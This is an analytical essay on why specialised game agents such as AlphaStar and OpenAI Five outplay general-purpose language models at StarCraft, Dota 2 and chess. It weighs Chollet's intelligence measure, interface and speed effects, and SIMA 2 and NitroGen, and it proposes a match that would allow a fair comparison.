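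Chess needs a much simpler harness, because the whole position fits on one line of text and the model doesn't have to keep a map. The top language models have time to think and rarely make illegal moves, but engines remain far stronger. Most of that gap comes from training on chess, as results from chess-trained transformers suggest, and from the engines' fast, exact search. A little of it may come from language models misreading the position.

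Slowness is therefore only one of several handicaps. StarCraft requires long memory, as Pokémon does, and precise play against opponents who exploit mistakes, as chess does. If a match paused for every decision, the best general-purpose models would probably be much stronger than the beginners Swerdlow saw, especially with a good harness, but they would still lack the equivalent of AlphaStar's 44 days of practice.

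## What the gap has been taken to show

People have drawn at least four conclusions from the gap between specialised agents and language models. Some conclude that the specialised agents' skill was never a sign of intelligence, and others that language models can't plan. Others attribute the gap to interfaces and speed, or expect general-purpose models to catch up anyway. Each conclusion rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

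### Skill bought with experience

The AI researcher François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, used OpenAI Five as an example of skill without intelligence. Applied to both agents, the argument is:

1. Skill is a sign of intelligence only if the player acquired it efficiently, from limited experience and prior knowledge.
2. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar needed enormous amounts of experience.
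3. Their skill did not transfer to other games, or even to all of their own.
4. Their success was therefore not a sign of intelligence.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

θ is the level of skill the learner has to reach, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the learner to that level, with each course weighted by its probability p(C). GD, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far the task goes beyond what the training covered. P is the relevant knowledge the learner starts with, and E is the relevant new information it receives during training.

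Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task where GD is 0.5, and both start with a P of 0.2. If one needs an E of 0.3 and the other an E of 4.8, the fractions are 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1 and 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1. By this measure, the second learner is a tenth as intelligent as the first, even though it plays just as well.

Chollet's example of "buying" skill is a huge lookup table. It stores a good action for each situation it has seen, and in a new situation it uses the closest match. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well. Adding entries would keep improving its play but not its ability to learn anything else.

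The premise about experience is well supported. OpenAI estimated that OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, roughly 20,000 times as much as a professional with 20,000 hours of practice (about 2.3 years). Hours are only a proxy for E, which measures information, and people start with much more relevant knowledge than a random network. But it is hard to see how that could make up for a factor of 20,000, and OpenAI named reducing the amount of experience as a next challenge.

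The evidence on transfer is more mixed. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of 7,257 public games, so "very brittle" is too strong as a general description of it. Chollet called it that because ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably within days. His point about its small pool of heroes is better, because a strong human can play a new hero well at the first attempt. He suggested measuring how much practice an agent needs with new heroes, or with a similar game such as League of Legends.

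OpenAI had already done something close to the hero test. It trained OpenAI Five for several weeks with up to 25 heroes, and the agent played the new ones at about the level of a 95th-percentile Dota 2 player. It wasn't improving fast enough to play them at a professional level before the match with OG, so OpenAI left them out. Without a control agent trained from scratch, nobody can tell how much the earlier training helped, but the agent clearly learned new heroes far more slowly than a person does.

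OpenAI Five did transfer one skill without extra training. It had only played alongside copies of itself, yet it could cooperate with human teammates, which surprised OpenAI.

AlphaStar had a weakness similar to the one Chollet described. David Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University, told *Scientific American* that it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before ("AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II").

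The usual reply is that the training methods were general even though the agents weren't. Google DeepMind and Berner et al. both argued this, and the later self-play agents for Stratego and Generals.io are some evidence for it.

Chollet's own framework is compatible with the reply, because it separates the process that acquires a skill from the program that results and attributes intelligence only to the process. On that view, a test of intelligence should assess the training procedure rather than the finished agent. The procedure can be applied to many games, but it starts almost from scratch in each one and needs billions of steps again. It would therefore still do badly on Chollet's measure, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills.

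The conclusion depends on accepting Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, includes the objection that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but probably not all of it. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve difficult goals could still count OpenAI Five's win over OG as a sign of it.

Language models do not score especially well on Chollet's measure either. They start with a very large P (prior knowledge), because their training text includes guides to the games they play. A model that plays StarCraft at beginner level after training on so much advice is not obviously an efficient learner, even if it has never played a match.

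### Can language models plan and adapt?

The pessimistic argument about language models is:

1. Good StarCraft requires planning ahead and adapting to the opponent.
2. Language models play StarCraft like beginners.
3. Only an inability to plan and adapt explains such poor play.
4. Language models therefore cannot plan or adapt.

No prominent researcher seems to defend this in such general terms, but narrower versions exist. Swerdlow concluded that Grok models are "not smart enough to play Brood War yet". Google DeepMind's SIMA Team argues in *SIMA 2* (2025) that skilled action in a virtual world is a separate ability, which training on text and images alone does not produce.

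The SIMA Team tested two ordinary Gemini models on short tasks in ten virtual environments, mostly commercial games. The models had to work from the screen and use a keyboard and mouse. Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even though the researchers had worked hard on the prompts.

These scores are very low, but they don't separate failures of planning from failures of control. A model that knows it should chop down a tree still fails if it can't steer towards it. Human novices are less likely to have this problem because they have usually used a mouse for years.

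Language models also had less time to think than a novice, who can keep training workers while wondering what the opponent is doing. A model may do nothing for 30 seconds while it reasons. The difference in practice games may matter even more. In Brood War Bench, each configuration met each opponent once, and Swerdlow describes no practice games and no notes carried from one match to the next. A human beginner would normally lose a few games, work out why, and try something else.

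The SIMA Team's tests of people show how much a first attempt can understate a player's ability. The team recruited people who had played video games but not Minecraft or ASKA, a Viking survival game, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic rules. They completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The researchers counted only first attempts because people learned so much within two or three tasks that they were no longer novices.

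Language models have adapted when tests gave them time and feedback. Claude Fable 5 finished a whole Pokémon game from screenshots. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar environments and is a successor to a test from Chollet's 2019 paper. The best models in StarSkirmish practised against bots that were beating them and revised their code. These results are hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan or adapt.

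In the StarCraft games, models kept sending soldiers into defended bases one at a time, and this still needs explaining. People usually stop doing this after a few losses, but nobody appears to have tested whether a language model would. A cheap test would be to have Astra play 20 games against the same opponent and keep notes between them. This would cost about $211 at its tournament cost of $10.54 per game.

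### Is it all interface and speed?

A more charitable argument puts the whole gap down to the conditions of play:

1. Specialised agents received exact data and could act quickly and precisely.
2. Language models often receive cruder information and take seconds to act.
3. Such differences can decide a real-time match.
4. The gap is therefore a product of interface and speed.

Korzekwa made a related argument about AlphaStar's 2018 wins over human professionals, but not about language models. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the more modest point that a language model using game-specific commands gets different support than an agent using a keyboard and mouse does.

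If the argument were right, it would predict several things that researchers have already tested.

| Prediction | Evidence | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| One model's results vary greatly with the interface | GPT-4o-mini won 92% of its StarCraft II games with simple commands and none with detailed control | Yes |
| Specialised agents lose their advantage at human speed | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with a camera and a limit on its actions | No |
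| Language models catch up when the game waits | Chess engines remain far ahead, and Qwen3-32B lost most of its paused StarCraft II games | No |
| Faster settings of the same model win more | Astra's slowest setting had the best record in Brood War | No, though the range of speeds was narrow |

*GameWorld* (2026) adds a small example of how the interface can affect play. The same model played the same Mario game twice, once with direct keyboard and mouse commands and once with higher-level actions like those a person might describe in words, and it played differently each time. A single pair of runs is not enough to measure the size of the effect.

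The strongest evidence against the speed explanation comes from DeepMind's test of action limits. In a small-scale experiment, Vinyals and colleagues limited one version of AlphaStar to 26 actions per minute. It still had an Elo of 1,145, compared with 603 for the built-in AI's Elite level, a lead that corresponds to winning about 96% of games. Astra played like a beginner in Brood War at almost the same rate, 25.7 actions per minute on its fastest setting.

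The comparison is imperfect because AlphaStar and Astra played different versions of StarCraft. AlphaStar could also respond in a fraction of a second when it chose to act, while Astra might still be reasoning about something that had happened half a minute earlier, so delay could explain part of Astra's weakness. But a player can evidently do very well with 26 actions a minute if it takes the right ones at the right time.

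Nobody has equalised the interface, command rate and delay all at once, and the interface alone can have an enormous effect. A defender could point this out, but the paused games are still a problem for this view because they remove delay entirely.

### Will general-purpose models absorb the specialised agents?

The last argument is a forecast:

1. General-purpose models keep acquiring skills that once needed a specialised system.
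2. Scale was the main thing earlier game agents lacked, and general-purpose models have plenty of it.
3. A single model can operate almost any game through its screen and controls.
4. General-purpose models will therefore come to match specialised agents at their own games.

Elon Musk made perhaps the boldest version of this claim when he said Grok 5 would be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting (VnExpress).

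OpenAI's experience gives some support to the premise about scale. OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it expected existing methods to fail, which would force it to invent better ones. One candidate was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent sets its own goals and learns how to reach them. Instead, OpenAI found that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". It attributed its improvement from the losses in August 2018 to the win over OG to eight times as much training computation. The later version won 99.9% of its games against the earlier one.

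OpenAI scaled up practice at Dota 2, so its result is good evidence that an agent gets better with far more practice at one game, but much weaker evidence that a language model will reach the same level of play by reading more text. The result would apply more directly to general-purpose models if developers trained them on large amounts of play.

Several groups have tried to absorb the skills of specialised agents into one general model. An early example was DeepMind's Gato, a single network from 2022 that handled many games and other tasks. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) groups it with agents that learned from recordings of people or of reinforcement-learning agents. When the recordings come from specialised agents, the general model learns directly from their play, but somebody has to train the specialists first.

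Later projects moved towards controls that work in any game. *Game-TARS* (2025) replaced game-specific commands, such as those used in StarCraft research, with mouse movements, clicks and key presses. An agent with these controls can at least attempt any computer game, though it must learn to combine many small movements to do what AlphaStar did with one structured action.

#### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2 in November 2025. It built the agent by fine-tuning Gemini Flash-Lite, mostly on recorded human play with written instructions. A smaller set of data added reasoning and dialogue generated by Gemini Pro. DeepMind then trained the agent on tasks with reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 works from the screen image, as a person does, and controls a mouse and 96 keys.

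On the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. Its success rate was also far higher than the 3.2% that an untuned Flash-Lite achieved. SIMA 2 remained weaker in combat, where some tasks need split-second decisions, and in gathering resources.

SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in both Minecraft and ASKA, which were absent from its training. It completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories. *SIMA 2* describes this as approaching the level of people on their first attempts, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people more often ran out of time while the agent more often explored badly.

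The tasks were also much easier than winning a competitive match. A typical one was to gather wood or find a campfire, usually with no intelligent opponent. The researchers did not compare SIMA 2 with a specialised agent in any of the games, so its results can't show that it has a specialised agent's skill.

Learning to play also reduced the model's general ability. After all its training, it scored 8.4% lower than the base model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test, in relative terms. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but a drop of almost a fifth in the science score seems substantial for a model that is supposed to keep adding skills without losing old ones.

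#### NitroGen

Magne and colleagues instead used published videos in which players show their controller in a corner of the screen, with each button lighting up as they press it. The researchers trained one network to read these displays, which gave them 40,000 hours of play with known actions from more than 1,000 games. They then trained NitroGen to imitate the players. It takes a single small image and produces the next 16 actions.

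To test transfer, NitroGen's researchers left one game out of its training, then fine-tuned it on that game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same data. With 30 hours of data from a 3D action role-playing game, NitroGen's success rate was 52% higher in combat, 25% higher in navigation and 5% higher on tasks specific to that game.

These are relative improvements. If the network trained from scratch had succeeded 25% of the time in combat, for example, a 52% improvement would raise that to 38%. NitroGen mostly carried over skills that action games have in common. That is discouraging for transfer to StarCraft, where much of the skill is knowing the game's particular units, buildings and openings.

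NitroGen also can't plan over long periods or follow instructions, and the software froze the game while the model chose its actions. Magne and colleagues did not compare NitroGen with human players or specialised agents. It is probably more a starting point for training agents than a competitor to AlphaStar.

#### Building a specialist instead

Sharing one agent across tasks doesn't always remove the specialised work. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), researchers entered one agent, based on Gemini's Flash models, in four computer-vision competitions. The agent used the same general instructions and the same mouse and keyboard controls in all four. But the researchers built separate software for each competition, so some of the specialisation moved from the agent to the tools around it.

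Some researchers doubt that general-purpose models should aim to absorb specialised skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet he is far weaker than the best chess programs. On this view, people are good at adapting to tasks that mattered during their evolution, and there is little reason to build one general AI system to learn every skill.

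Cost also favours specialised agents, at least for games. Astra's best setting cost $10.54 per game in Brood War, so 1,000 games would cost $10,540. Training the superhuman Stratego agent cost only a few thousand dollars in total. These are different games, but a specialised agent costs very little to run once it has been trained.

A general-purpose model could also build a specialist agent. The one-hour bots that McPheeters tested were still weak, but a model with time to use self-play would need to be good at machine learning rather than at StarCraft.

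Training a specialist this way requires a simulator that can run the task an enormous number of times. Games usually provide one, but many other tasks don't, and OpenAI acknowledged that collecting so much experience for them can be impractical. A model that performs well with little practice would be much more valuable for those tasks. The case for absorption is therefore weakest in games like StarCraft, where specialists are easiest to train.

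No general-purpose model has matched the best specialised agent in StarCraft, Dota 2 or chess. SIMA 2 shows that training on gameplay can turn a language model that could barely act into a competent player of many games, but not how well the same approach would work against opponents who exploit mistakes.

### Three results without a common scale

The headline results come from very different tests, so comparing them doesn't show the size of the gap. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players, a language model beat the level-five built-in AI, and Astra won all 18 of its games against other models.

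| | AlphaStar | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-6 Astra, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | StarCraft II | StarCraft II | Brood War |
| Opponents | Ranked human players | Level-five built-in AI | Other language models |
| Record | 61 wins in 90 games | 12 wins in 20 games | 18 wins in 18 games |
| Help from scripts | None with decisions | Scripts fought the battles | None reported |
| Clock | Real time | Probably paused | Real time |

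Win rates rank these systems in the wrong order, with Astra first at 100%, AlphaStar second at 68% and GPT-4 Turbo third at 60%. AlphaStar's win rate was modest because Battle.net kept pairing it with very strong human players, including professionals, as Scientific American noted.

Converting the results to Elo doesn't help much. GPT-4 Turbo's 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points over the built-in AI. But with only 20 games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which corresponds to a range from a deficit of about 100 points to a lead of about 250.

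Astra won all 18 games, so its Elo rating can't be calculated exactly, because the formula gives a 100% chance of winning only to an infinitely stronger player, but a lower limit can be estimated. If all its opponents were equally strong and Astra's chance of beating each was p, its chance of winning all 18 games would be p^18, which is below 5% when p is below about 85%. An 85% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points, so Astra was probably at least that much stronger than the typical model in the tournament.

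AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of roughly 90,000 players, which left about 180 above it. This percentile doesn't measure its odds of beating any of them. If many beginners joined Battle.net, AlphaStar's percentile would rise even if it played no better.

GPT-4 Turbo is about 70 points stronger than the level-five AI, and Astra is at least 300 points stronger than a typical model in Swerdlow's tournament. Comparing the two depends on the difference in strength between the level-five AI and that typical model. Nobody has measured this difference, and every possible value fits the results equally well.

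AlphaStar and GPT-4 Turbo are weakly linked because systems related to each played StarCraft II's built-in AI, though GPT-4 Turbo had help from scripts. Astra has no link to either and played a different game.

### A match that would allow a comparison

A useful match would start with Chollet's conditions for comparing two learners: the same tasks, a fixed level of skill to reach, and reasonably similar prior knowledge. The organiser can then compare how much experience each learner needs. Prior knowledge can't be matched exactly, because language models were trained on text about StarCraft and AlphaStar was not, but the organiser can at least record what each player received in advance.

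The match could work as follows:

- **Game:** All players use the same version of StarCraft II, the same maps and the same race.
- **Interface:** Everyone receives AlphaStar's list of units with its camera restriction, written out as text for the language models. No scripts make decisions.
- **Speed and precision:** Everyone has AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions per five seconds and the same minimum reaction time. Software adds small errors to the targets, so that no program clicks perfectly.
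- **Opponents:** Everyone plays opponents from one ladder, which runs from the easiest built-in AI to Grandmasters.
- **Clock:** Each language model plays one set of games at full speed and another with the game paused while it decides.
- **Practice:** The organiser rates each player at the start, after 20 practice games and after 200.

The ladder supplies the missing L − M. Astra might lose every game to a Grandmaster while AlphaStar wins every game against a beginner, so neither opponent alone could be used to rate both. Each player needs opponents that it sometimes beats and sometimes loses to. If neighbouring opponents on the ladder also play each other, their results connect the beginners to the Grandmasters and put everyone's rating on the same scale.

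Comparing results under the two clocks shows how much of the gap comes from Astra's slowness. If Astra gained 600 points when the game waited for it and still trailed AlphaStar by 900, slowness would account for 600 points of the original 1,500-point gap. The organiser could measure the interface's effect in the same way, by repeating the games with TextStarCraft II's short reports and fighting scripts.

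The practice games test whether a language model learns from its losses as a human beginner does. The organiser could also test adaptation by finishing with a new map or a changed unit that none of the developers knew about. AlphaStar might do badly on this test, since DeepMind restricted it to maps it had trained on.

About 100 games per rating would be enough for a rough answer. With evenly matched opponents, the standard error of the win rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, which gives a margin of about 70 Elo points either way. Testing each language model with two clocks and three levels of practice would take 600 rated games. Those 600 games would cost about $6,300 at Astra's Brood War price, and the practice games would be extra. Getting the specialised agent would be harder, because DeepMind would have to supply AlphaStar or someone would have to train a comparable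 agent.

Musk's proposed League of Legends match would meet some of these conditions, since it would limit Grok 5 to a camera and human speed. But Grok would play only the best team in the world, so losing every game wouldn't show whether it was a beginner or nearly professional.
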